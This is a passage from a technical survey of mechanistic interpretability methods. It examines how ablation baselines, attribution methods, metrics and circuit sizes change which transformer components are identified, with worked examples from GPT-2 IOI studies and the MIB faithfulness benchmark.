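Under single ablation, changing the replacement value from zero to the mean moves the average backup head up by about 20 places relative to the other heads. This is direct evidence that the replacement value changes a ranking in a real model. But the AUC measures only how eight heads rank, so resample and Gaussian replacement could rank the remaining heads very differently even though their AUCs are almost the same.

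For finding backup heads, comparing each head's effect before and after removing the name movers makes a larger difference than any change in the value that replaces the head. The comparison also shrinks the gap between the best and worst replacements from 0.150 to 0.033.

The choice of replacement still affects how large the new method's advantage appears. The paper's main comparison gives 0.941 for the conditional ranking and 0.665 for GradDrop, the best of its gradient-based rankings of the intact model. Plain single ablation with mean replacement reaches 0.753, so using it as the baseline would reduce the apparent gain over intact-model scores.

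This does not make mean ablation more accurate in general. A dormant backup contributes little in the intact model, so a low rank is correct if the ranking is meant to show what that model uses. The test also suits the conditional method, because Wang and colleagues first identified the backups by how they responded when the name movers were removed.

The conditional ranking depends on removing the name movers first. When other sets of three heads were removed instead, matched to the name movers for depth and for the damage their removal causes, the AUC fell to about 0.40. The support is weaker beyond IOI. Across 12 tests covering four groups of heads, the rank correlation between the conditional score and a separate measure of repair was positive in 11 tests but averaged 0.123.

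The IOI results also seem to conflict with those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found that removing the name movers barely changed most of the backup heads' scores. The two studies removed and scored heads differently, so the amount of self-repair a researcher sees may depend on the intervention.

### Zero and mean ablation in a string-editing model

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) give evidence in *Circuit Compositions* that the baseline can change which components are selected, as well as how they rank. They trained a small transformer with about 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols. Six of the operations are unary and change a single string, for example by copying or reversing it. The other four are binary and take two strings, for example to join them or to delete one.

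For each operation, Mondorf and colleagues learned a mask over the model's individual neurons, which are much smaller units than heads or MLP blocks. The mask keeps some neurons' activations and replaces the rest. They trained it to preserve the full model's predictions while keeping as few neurons as possible. They did this once with zeros as the replacement values and once with each neuron's average activation on prompts for the same operation.

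The zero-ablation circuits performed much like the mean-ablation circuits on binary operations but not on unary ones. The circuits were similar in size, but their components also differed, mostly for unary operations. Chance variation in training probably doesn't explain these differences, because repeating the training with different random seeds gave the same masks.

Unary circuits are generally smaller, which may explain the pattern. The smallest circuit, for copying, keeps about 13% of the activations, while the largest, for joining two strings in reverse order, keeps 39%. In a smaller circuit, more neurons are replaced, so the replacement value has more influence on the inputs to the remaining neurons. Mondorf and colleagues similarly conclude that a circuit's behaviour depends on what it leaves out as well as what it keeps.

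Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. Two random sets that each contain 39% of the neurons have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.24, compared with 0.07 for sets of 13%. Some of the better agreement on binary operations could therefore come from their larger circuits.

Under both zero and mean ablation, the unary circuits overlapped with one another more than the binary circuits did. So, at least in this model, changing the replacement value can change which components are in each circuit without changing which group of circuits overlaps more.

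### Comparisons that change more than the baseline

Other studies report large disagreements between interventions, but those interventions differ in more than the replacement value. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined a transformer that makes predictions from tabular data. Each of its 18 layers has three heads that compare columns of the data. One of their two tasks was to predict a × b + c from a, b and c. For each head number, the table gives the largest effect, in standard deviations, and the layer where it occurs.

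| Head number | Largest ablation effect | Largest patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015, layer 13 | 0.228, layer 13 |
| 1 | 0.016, layer 12 | 0.196, layer 12 |
| 2 | 0.076, layer 0 | 0.228, layer 6 |

Ablation and patching rank different components first. Ablating head 2 in layer 0 has an effect about five times as large as that of any other head number. Under patching, all three head numbers have similar peaks, and head 2's is in layer 6. Each layer has its own heads, so L0H2 and L6H2 are separate components that share a number, although Gupta and colleagues describe them as one head that is most necessary at one depth and most able to restore the answer at another.

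Gupta and colleagues ablated heads in a normal run but patched clean outputs into a corrupted run, and they don't state which value replaced an ablated head's output. The disagreement therefore can't be attributed to the baseline, because the direction of the intervention also changed. An early head whose output is useful only when the rest of the model works normally would produce this disagreement, like one input of the AND gate described earlier.

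On the second task, squaring the sum of 50 numbers, head 2's ablation effect peaked in layer 16 and its patching effect in layer 13. The patching effect in layer 13 was negative, meaning inserting the clean output moved the prediction further from the clean answer. That head's rank therefore depends heavily on whether the ranking keeps the effect's sign.

Two rankings labelled "zero ablation" may not measure the same thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compares two implementations in GPT-2 small. The first zeroes a head's slice of the joined head outputs before the layer's output matrix multiplies them, which removes that head. The second zeroes a slice of the same size after the multiplication, which removes part of every head's contribution because the matrix has already mixed them.

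Huang found the incorrect version in existing code. On a task of repeating the last word of a four-word sequence, the two versions' scores had a rank correlation of 0.110, and their top-five lists had no heads in common. The top-five lists also had no overlap in DistilGPT2, a smaller model. A difference between zero and mean ablation results from two codebases could therefore come from a coding error rather than the baseline.

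### Which components move most between baselines

Components that write a large, nearly constant output are the clearest candidates for a change in rank, because only zero ablation removes the constant. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a likely case in a model trained to continue number sequences. Mean-ablating the first layer's heads raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the weights of one of these heads suggested that it mainly adds a fixed vector.

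Early layers may contain many such components. With the correct code, four of the five heads that Huang's zero ablation ranks highest are in GPT-2 small's first two layers. The ranking was stable across two halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974, and the five heads had a far larger effect on new prompts than random heads did. But evidence that they matter specifically for copying was weak. Compared with random heads, their additional effect on copying over arithmetic had a p-value of 0.078, which rose to 0.274 in a larger rerun. The model may need these heads for almost any text. Huang suggests mean or resample ablation as a next check but didn't run it, so we don't know how many of the five would remain in the top five.

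*Conditional Co-Ablation* shows that backup heads also change rank, but the reason is less clear. A backup head's average output might differ from its output on a particular prompt, in which case mean ablation would disturb the model even while the head is dormant. The AUC alone isn't enough to test this explanation.

The evidence is thinnest for large language models. The two studies that compare rankings under several replacements both use GPT-2 small on IOI, and the string-editing study uses neurons in a small specialised model. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* compares the damage from removing the same five heads under different replacements, so it doesn't measure how much the top-five lists overlap. Measuring that would require ranking all 1,024 heads again with mean ablation, which takes one run per head for each prompt.

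## Experiments that vary many analytic choices at once

Most of the comparisons so far change one choice, such as the gradient or the replacement value, and hold the rest fixed. They can show that a choice matters, but not whether it matters more than the metric, the prompts or chance variation in the data. A few studies test this by varying many choices together. These studies select edges rather than whole components. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks but 32,491 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Two circuits can therefore share few edges even if they include most of the same components.

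### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether circuits could serve as evidence for this documentation, and specifically whether two competent analysts with the same model and software but different reasonable settings would describe the model in the same way.

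Mahale tested GPT-2 small on IOI, varying seven choices and taking every option from a published implementation. The discovery objective determines how gradients score the edges. The ablation operator determines what replaces the edges left out of a circuit. Five of the seven operators use corrupted prompts, which Mahale generated in four ways, which gives 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption. Combining these with six objectives, two prompt variants and five random seeds gives 1,320 scorings of the edges. A seventh objective crashed on every run because of an error in the software library.

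Four metrics and three thresholds then determined how many edges to keep, from 10 to 10,000, which brings the total to 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned it into a short statement. The statement says whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications give different statements:

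flip rate = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all statements) / (N(N − 1))

Here n is the number of specifications that produce a particular statement, and N is 7,561. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of specifications, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%.

To measure the influence of each choice, Mahale compared only pairs of specifications that agree on it.

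| Choice held fixed | Options | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 4 | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Ablation operator | 7 | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Discovery objective | 6 | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Threshold | 3 | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| Type of corruption | 4 | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 0.723 | 0.008 |
| Seed (which prompts the sample contains) | 5 | 0.731 | 0.001 |

At face value, the metric matters more than four times as much as the ablation operator or the discovery objective. But the grid covers only two attribution methods, edge attribution patching and a version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), so the 0.030 doesn't include the difference between grad methods and full patching, or between EAP-IG and RelP.

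Fixing one choice at a time also understates the effect of choices that act together. The interaction between ablation and corruption explains 78.8% of the variance in log circuit size, while ablation alone explains 4.4% and the metric 0.7%. Suppose ablation 1 gives large circuits with corruption 1 and small ones with corruption 2, and ablation 2 does the reverse. Fixing only the ablation still leaves an even mix of large and small circuits, but fixing both choices removes the variation. Fixing ablation and corruption together might therefore lower the flip rate by much more than one would expect from the 0.030 and 0.022 in the table.

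### Unequal circuit sizes

Mahale reports that the median pair of circuits has a Jaccard overlap of 4%. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Even if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit, their Jaccard overlap is only 0.1%. A third of the 7,561 circuits have 10 edges, and more than a quarter have 10,000.

The effect of varying the cut-off can be calculated from the number of circuits of each size. If every specification had ranked the edges identically and only the cut-off had varied, the median overlap would still have been 5%. The mean is more informative, because it would have been about 29% with identical rankings and Mahale measured 14%. The rankings therefore disagree substantially, but much less than the 4% figure suggests.

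Circuit size also affects the flip rate, partly because the statement includes size. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges were described as "early layers, distributed", so much of the apparent contradiction between early and late layers is a contrast between large and small circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell from 0.73 to 0.27, a far larger drop than from fixing any of the seven choices. The rate stayed at 0.27 when size was also removed from the statement, leaving only the layers.

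However, the 0.27 flip rate is an average over circuits of very different sizes. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which account for about 40% of the equal-size pairs, include so much of the model that they all lead to the same statement. Among circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer, which are small enough for a researcher to study, the flip rate averages about 0.45 and ranges from 0.34 to 0.58 depending on size.

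Unequal circuit sizes reversed a comparison with chance. Over all pairs, the discovered circuits had a higher flip rate (0.73) than random sets of edges with the same mix of sizes (0.68), but with size fixed, their flip rate was lower (0.27 against 0.42). The random sets had looked stable because those with 1,000 or more edges touch all 156 components and always give the same statement.

The discarded specifications limit what we can conclude about the metric from the grid. Mahale kept 3,947 of the 3,960 specifications that used comprehensiveness (how much performance drops when the circuit is removed), but only 877 of the 3,960 that used sufficiency (how well the circuit performs alone). Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining circuits instead of a quarter, and some of the metric's apparent influence may come from this imbalance. The study also covers only one model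 and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but hadn't run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Changes of method compared with resampled data

The seed hardly affected Mahale's statements, but those statements describe circuits only coarsely. Individual edges are more sensitive to the sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) resampled the prompts in each dataset 100 times with replacement and ran EAP-IG on each resample. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56 across models and tasks, although the method and settings were the same. The overlap was 0.67 for GPT-2 small on IOI and 0.34 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

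They also varied the settings on fixed data. Their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on subject–verb agreement can be compared directly with those from resampling. The reference circuit has 25 edges and comes from EAP-IG with corrupted outputs as replacement values. Each of the first six rows changes one setting.

| Change from the reference | Edges in the new circuit | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
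| Replacement: mean output | 24 | 0.96 |
| Replacement: separate mean at each token position | 22 | 0.81 |
| Scores combined by median instead of sum | 21 | 0.84 |
| Gradient: average of clean and corrupted runs | 16 | 0.58 |
| Gradient: attribution patching | 18 | 0.54 |
| Gradient: integrated between activations instead of inputs | 24 | 0.53 |
| Same settings, resampled data (average of all pairs) | varies | 0.69 |

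Changing the gradient altered the circuit more than resampling did, while changing the replacement value or the way of combining scores altered it less than resampling. The attribution method is therefore the main source of disagreement here. But each of the first six rows compares only two circuits, and all seven circuits are poor, giving a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of the prompts. Better circuits might respond differently.

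Méloux and colleagues emphasise two much lower overlaps in the same model, 0.086 and 0.071, both with the median circuit of the seven variants. The first comes from a task where the model completes a range of years with a later year. The two circuits have 10 and 28 edges and share three, and they were found using different replacement values and different ways of combining scores. The second comes from IOI, where circuits of nine and six edges share one. Sharing one more edge would have roughly doubled that overlap, to 0.15. Resampling alone gives average overlaps of only 0.33 and 0.34 on these two tasks, so the low values can't be attributed entirely to the settings.

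Circuit size also affects the overlap here. On the years task, changing only the replacement value from the mean to the corrupted output gave an overlap of 0.57. The circuit had 28 edges with the mean and 16 with the corrupted output, so an overlap of 0.57 means that all 16 edges of the smaller circuit are in the larger one.

Some of the variation comes from real differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, an edge's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average size. With attribution patching, the variation was often larger than the average. A score with twice the relative spread needs four times as many prompts to average to the same precision. A gradient method can therefore make a ranking less stable under resampling as well as less accurate, so the effects of method and noise can't be fully separated.

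Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found with each set. Replacing EAP-IG's formula with conductance, the mathematically correct version, made the circuits at least as stable, and often more stable. Part of EAP-IG's instability under resampling therefore comes from its scoring formula.

Analyses can also select different edges but still identify the same small part of the model as important. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the years task in GPT-2 small while varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, but just seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

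Methods that don't rank edges by gradient are sensitive to similar choices. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ACDC, which patches edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. They varied only the arbitrary order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer. With corrupted outputs as replacements, the circuits for IOI averaged 353 edges, and 29% of the edges found by any run appeared in every run. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and the shared fraction was 4%.

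Chen and colleagues found that the metric mattered as well. Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep by training a mask over them. When they trained the mask to match the model's full set of predictions on indirect object identification (IOI), the least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.34. The lowest overlap was 0.06 when they trained it only to get the answer right.

### Can different edges do the same job?

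One reply to all these results is that the different sets of components implement the same mechanism. If a model has several equivalent routes, small changes in the data or settings may decide which one a method keeps. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model receives a list of random words in which a five-word sequence occurs twice, and must predict the word that followed the first occurrence. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and ran ACDC three times per band on five Pythia models.

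In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from repeated runs on the same band had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.39. Yet in every model, circuits kept essentially all their accuracy when tested on data from another run. The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time.

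To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

The choice of ablation affected one detail. When the researchers replaced the excluded edges with corrupted outputs, edges found for only one frequency band improved accuracy slightly more on that band than on others, by 0.016 to 0.029. The difference was not significant with zero or mean ablation, but zero ablation left the larger models close to chance on this test, which would make any difference hard to detect.

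Mahale rejects the idea that the GPT-2 circuits are interchangeable, because they get different examples right. Pairs of circuits agreed about 60.3% of the time on whether an example was answered correctly. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement expected from each circuit's accuracy alone:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The result was 0.015, which means that the expected agreement was already about 59.7%.

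A low kappa is weak evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms, because circuits that share a mechanism can still make unrelated mistakes. Suppose two such circuits each get 95% of examples right and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of examples, exactly the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero. Mahale's smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, about as often as a guess between the two names. They barely perform the task, so we can't infer from their low kappa whether they would perform it by different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a kappa near zero between circuits for the same frequency band, even though those circuits transferred almost perfectly.

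Although there is evidence that repeated ACDC runs find equivalent circuits, different scoring methods can produce circuits of the same size that are not interchangeable. When Bayat Makou and colleagues selected as many edges with EAP-IG as with ACDC, the two sets had Jaccard overlaps of 0.28 to 0.60. In the four larger models, the ACDC circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while the EAP-IG circuits kept 2–15%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to reach half the model's accuracy.

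Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for different circuits. They trained a mask to find a circuit that performs IOI with all edges outside it set to zero, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. Both circuits answered every example correctly. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Random sets of edges of those sizes would share about 46.

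In 20 runs of the search without the penalty, only 20 edges appeared in every circuit, or 0.3% of all the edges found. This percentage isn't comparable to a pairwise overlap, because even an edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each circuit has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20.

They argue that these circuits differ from self-repair because they coexist during normal operation instead of taking over after damage. But their main test runs each circuit with the rest of the model zeroed. This shows that each circuit can do the task alone, not that the intact model uses both.

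Their smallest example is a three-edge circuit that runs from the input through the first MLP block to head L10H7 and then to the output. It gets 86.7% of IOI examples right. Wang and colleagues identified L10H7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the right answer's logit in the full model. The circuit keeps only the head's value input, so its attention can't depend on the words and is spread evenly over the prompt. The wrong name occurs twice and the right name once. If the head lowers the logit of every name it reads, it would lower the wrong name's logit more, and the right name would win. If this explanation is correct, the circuit gets the right answer by counting names, and L10H7 has the opposite effect from the one it has in the full model.

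## Testing a ranking by removing or keeping its top components

When two methods rank different components highest, one way to choose between them is to test each method's top k components. The removal test replaces the outputs of those components and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, to see whether the behaviour fails. The keep-only test replaces the outputs of all other components, to see whether the behaviour persists. Papers call the result of a removal test necessity, comprehensiveness or knockout, and the result of a keep-only test sufficiency or faithfulness.

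The two tests can disagree about the same component, much as noising and denoising do. The removal test misses a component that has a backup, and the keeping test misses one that works only together with others.

Some researchers run the keep-only test in the other direction, inserting the set's clean outputs into a corrupted run. Miller and colleagues point out that this is less strict. Components outside the set receive the inserted outputs and can pass clean information on, so the test attributes their contribution to the set.

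### A score for the whole ordering

Mueller and colleagues built the keep-only test into the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). They define the faithfulness of a set C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(N) is the metric for the full model, m(∅) is the metric with every component set to its corrupted value, and m(C) is the metric when only the components in C compute normally. This is the recovery score from activation patching, applied to a set instead of a single component.

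The benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from the top 0.1% of the ranking to the whole model, so that the result doesn't depend on one cut-off, and joins the points with straight lines. The area under this curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), for which higher is better. The area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), for which 0 is best. A ranking scores well on CPR if it finds components that help produce the right answer, and on CMD if the components it selects match the full model's behavior, including its mistakes.

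In the three-component model from the earlier sections, the metric is 12 on the clean prompt and 6 on the corrupted one. Activation patching ranks the components C, B, A. Keeping only C gives a metric of 10, which is a faithfulness of 0.67, and adding B raises faithfulness to 1. Zero ablation ranks the components A, C, B. Keeping only A gives a faithfulness of 0, because A is the same on both prompts, and adding C raises it to 0.67. The area under the faithfulness curve is 0.72 for activation patching and 0.39 for zero ablation, so activation patching's ranking scores higher on this test.

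A method's CPR and CMD may come from two different orderings. For any single ordering, CPR can't exceed 1 plus CMD, because CMD counts all the area between the curve and 1, including any area above 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 for EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small. These two figures must come from different circuits, which fits the benchmark's practice of ranking by signed score for one goal and by absolute score for the other.

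Edin and colleagues note another problem with CMD. A method that correctly gives a large absolute score to a component that opposes the right answer will add that component early. Faithfulness then drops, and the method gets a worse CMD score even though it scored the component correctly.

### Training a single ordering for every set size

Instead of scoring components and then testing the result, a method can learn scores that do well on the test. Arora and colleagues do this with Matryoshka attribution, named after the nested Russian dolls. Every component starts with a score of 0, and each training step goes as follows:

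1. Draw a set size k at random, along with a clean prompt and its corrupted partner.
2. Turn each score s into a mask value between 0 and 1, using the sigmoid function σ(s + c). The shift c is the same for every component, and the program picks it so that the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt, blending each component's output with its corrupted value. A mask value of 0.7 keeps 70% of the component's own output.
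4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to increase the logit difference in favour of the clean answer.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For k = 1, the shift is about −1.11 and the mask values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. For k = 2, the shift is about 1.11 and the mask values are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask value rises with k, but the order stays the same, so the scores have to give one ordering that works reasonably well at all sizes. Older mask-learning methods train for one size at a time, and covering the benchmark's sizes that way takes about 50 times as much computation.

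The method is closely related to the gradient scores described earlier. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores rank components in the same order as a version of integrated gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the path. Later steps depart from this ranking because they measure each gradient while other components are partly replaced, so the scores can reflect how components act together.

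Matryoshka attribution applied to edges has an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, on the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a hidden test set. The gain ranges from 46% to 343% across combinations of model and task.

### How to read a score of 5.6

The full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition. An average of 5.6 means the circuits produce a far larger logit difference in favour of the right answer than the full model does. This is possible because many components reduce that difference, as the negative name mover heads do in IOI. Suppose some components add a total of 6 to the logit difference, others subtract 3, and the corrupted value is 0. The full model's logit difference is then 3, but a circuit that leaves out the components that subtract reaches 6, for a faithfulness of 2.

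Arora and colleagues' method ranks first on CPR, but they criticise the measure because very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide poor faithfulness at others. They also object that CPR measures area on a linear scale, while the ten sizes are spaced roughly logarithmically, so large circuits dominate the score. In the sum that approximates the area, the circuit containing half the model has 40% of the weight, and all the circuits containing 5% of the model or less have about 7% combined. In GPT-2 small, 5% is seven components, about as many as a researcher might examine by hand.

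The weighting also gives a random ordering a CPR of about 0.25. Faithfulness stays near 0 until the circuit contains half the model, then rises to 1 at the full model, so the area under the curve is a triangle of about 0.25. Arad and colleagues report scores only slightly higher, between 0.26 and 0.30, for attribution patching of whole components on IOI in all four of the benchmark's models. That fits the earlier finding that attribution patching ranks MLP blocks poorly.

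Arora and colleagues propose a measure called compactness to reward small circuits. They count how often a circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, then average over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Matryoshka attribution scores either higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on which parts of the model are ranked.

One of their control experiments suggests how much of the CPR lead is overshoot. They trained component rankings on ten tasks using different training objectives. Training for the largest logit difference gave an average CPR of 1.67, and training to match the full model's predictions gave 0.98. Compactness was 0.52 in both cases, so the higher CPR came with no improvement in how often the circuits got the answer right. The leaderboard entry ranks edges, so this may not hold to the same degree there, but its CPR of 5.6 is not evidence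 that its ranking is nearly three times as good as the runner-up's.

### The test needs a replacement value too

Both tests must replace some components' outputs with other values. The choice of replacement raises the same problem here as it did for scoring, and it can determine which ranking scores better. The table gives the faithfulness of keeping one component of the three-component model under three replacements.

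| Component kept | Others set to zero | Others set to their average | Others set to their corrupted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

Zero ablation ranks A first, and A is the best component to keep when the others are set to zero. Mean ablation ranks B first, and B is the best to keep when the others are set to their averages. Activation patching ranks C first, and C is the best to keep when the others are set to their corrupted values. Each method's top component is the best one to keep only under that method's own replacement values. This match is exact here because the metric is a sum of separate terms, but it would be looser in a real model, where components interact.

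For the shared task, Arad and colleagues report results on real models for edge attribution patching with three baselines. They tested every resulting circuit with corrupted values outside it.

| Model and task | Measure (higher is better) | Mean baseline | Optimal constant | Corrupted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | CPR | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | CPR | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
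| Qwen-2.5, IOI | CPR | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Small model with a known IOI circuit | AUC | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Across 11 combinations of model and task, the corrupted-output baseline has a better CPR than the mean baseline in nine and a better CMD in all 11. One would expect this if the test favoured rankings built with its own replacement value. The last row shows results for a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance, so they could check a ranking against the known edges without replacing anything. There the corrupted-output baseline does slightly worse than the other two. The gap of 0.05 may mean little, and this is only one small model, but the baseline no longer has a large advantage.

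A defender of the benchmark could reply that the match is intended. Mueller and colleagues argue that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task, and a ranking built with a different baseline may measure importance for a different task. That reply is reasonable if the aim is to explain what distinguishes the two prompts, but the benchmark is still not a neutral test of baselines, because the choice of task already determines much of the result.

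The type of test can also favour a ranking. Arora and colleagues trained one version of their method by replacing everything outside the top set and another by replacing the top set itself. Each version did better than the other on the type of test that matched its training. They also repeated their experiments with zeros in place of corrupted outputs. Matryoshka attribution still did well, but gradient methods that had been strong with corrupted outputs did much worse. AttnLRP clearly beat expected gradients with zeros, although both had been among the better methods with corrupted outputs.

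### Removal is less sensitive to the replacement than keeping

*Through the Looking Glass* compares the two tests on the same components, using three ways of replacing components. The model has the architecture of GPT-2 small. The 46,080 components are single MLP neurons and single channels within attention heads, which are much smaller than whole heads or MLP blocks. The paper ranks them by their signed direct contribution to the predicted token's logit, then removes or keeps the selected components at the position where the model makes its prediction.

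| Replacement | Removing the set changed the prediction | Keeping only the set preserved it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resample | 75% | 3% |

The choice of replacement changes the result by seven percentage points when the top components are removed and by 30 when only those components are kept. In the keep-only test, a researcher who used only zeros would rate the set about ten times as good at preserving predictions as a researcher who used resampling would. The choice matters more in this test partly because it replaces nearly everything at that position, while removal replaces a few dozen components.

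The paper also explains why replacing outputs with zeros makes the kept set look best. Most of what the model writes at a position pushes away from the predicted token. Zeroing everything outside the set removes that opposition, so the token can still rank first even if the set supports it only weakly. Replacing those outputs with mean or resampled values leaves some of the opposition in place.

A ranking can fail a keep-only test even when its top components are important. In the same model, keeping the eight components with the largest contributions and zeroing the rest preserved 7% of predictions. A search that could choose any components found sets that worked, with a median size of eight, because it also included components that supply the others' inputs. A component near the output may contribute a lot in the full model but nothing once the components that supply its inputs are removed.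 Ranking components one at a time misses this dependence, so the top components of even an accurate ranking can fail as a circuit.

Small samples can also reverse a comparison. *Through the Looking Glass* compared two equal-sized sets of components, one found by tracing each important component's inputs back through the model and the other taken from the top of the ranking. On 28 predictions, the traced set preserved 54% and the top-ranked set preserved 32%. On 150 predictions, the figures were 60% and 65%. With 28 predictions, the margin of error on each percentage was about 19 points.

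In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) also found that removal was the more dependable test. They looked for attention heads that Llama-3.2 models use to classify the sentiment of Indonesian text, then tested those heads on Indonesian and four related languages. The circuit they found in the 3-billion-parameter model has about 52 of the 672 heads. They compared it with two sets of the same size, one of heads with scores near zero and one of heads chosen at random from outside the circuit. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the full model's, averaged over the five languages.

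| Heads | Kept, mean ablation | Kept, zero ablation | Lost on removal, mean ablation | Lost on removal, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 91 | 64 | 30 | 16 |
| Scores near zero | 62 | 70 | 6 | 6 |
| Random | 62 | 52 | 3 | −2 |

With mean ablation, the circuit does best on both tests. With zero ablation, keeping only the heads that the method scored as irrelevant (near zero) preserves more accuracy than keeping only the circuit, but removing those heads still lowers accuracy only slightly. Nur'aini and colleagues consider the removal result more informative here. They suggest that the near-zero heads may do well when kept because zeroing the rest eliminates interference, or because the model has redundant heads.

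The mean-ablation results were likely to favour the circuit because its scores measure how far a head's output departs from its mean. The researchers also pruned the circuit using a weighted sum of the two tests, both with mean ablation. The zero-ablation check is therefore fairer, and in that check the circuit keeps its lead only on the removal test.

Their keep-only percentages also need a baseline, because a model that always gave the same one of three labels would be right on a third of an evenly balanced test set. That is a large share of the full model's accuracy if the full model is weak. MIB's formula corrects for this by subtracting m(∅), and *Through the Looking Glass* excludes the 12% of predictions that were correct with nothing kept.

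Using zeros as the replacement values improved the keep-only result in *Through the Looking Glass* but lowered the score of the circuit here from 91% to 64%. No general correction can therefore convert a result from one replacement to another.

These two studies give some support to work that relies mainly on removal, such as Li and Subramani's. But removal still misses components that have a backup, and it no longer distinguishes between rankings when many components are removed. In *Through the Looking Glass*, removing the top 128 components changed nearly every prediction, but removing the top 128 from many other rankings might do the same.

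### The 2024 warning about faithfulness scores

Miller and colleagues raised most of these problems in 2024, using the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. The original paper reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. It used mean ablation of whole components and took account of the token position where each one acts. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

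- Replacing edges instead of whole components gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% when they kept the token positions.
- Inserting corrupted outputs gave lower scores than inserting means.
- Replacing outputs at every position, including positions where the circuit's components act, also lowered the scores. Some combinations of choices fell below 0%.
- Computing the mean over more prompts raised the scores.

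The score also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, or 100%. Taking the percentage on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. On IOI, taking percentages first gave substantially higher scores, and a few prompts had values in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model's average logit difference while far exceeding it on some prompts and falling short on others.

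A clear example comes from a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the function of each part is known. The program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and the edge isn't part of the circuit under that test. But setting the value to zero destroys the position information, so the edge is essential under zero ablation.

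Earlier researchers tested three circuit-finding methods against the circuit required under zero ablation, and none fully recovered it. But the methods replaced activations with values from other inputs, or estimated the effect of doing so. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the circuit required under that kind of replacement, all three recovered it perfectly. Even when a model's program is known, the correct circuit depends on the choice of replacement value.

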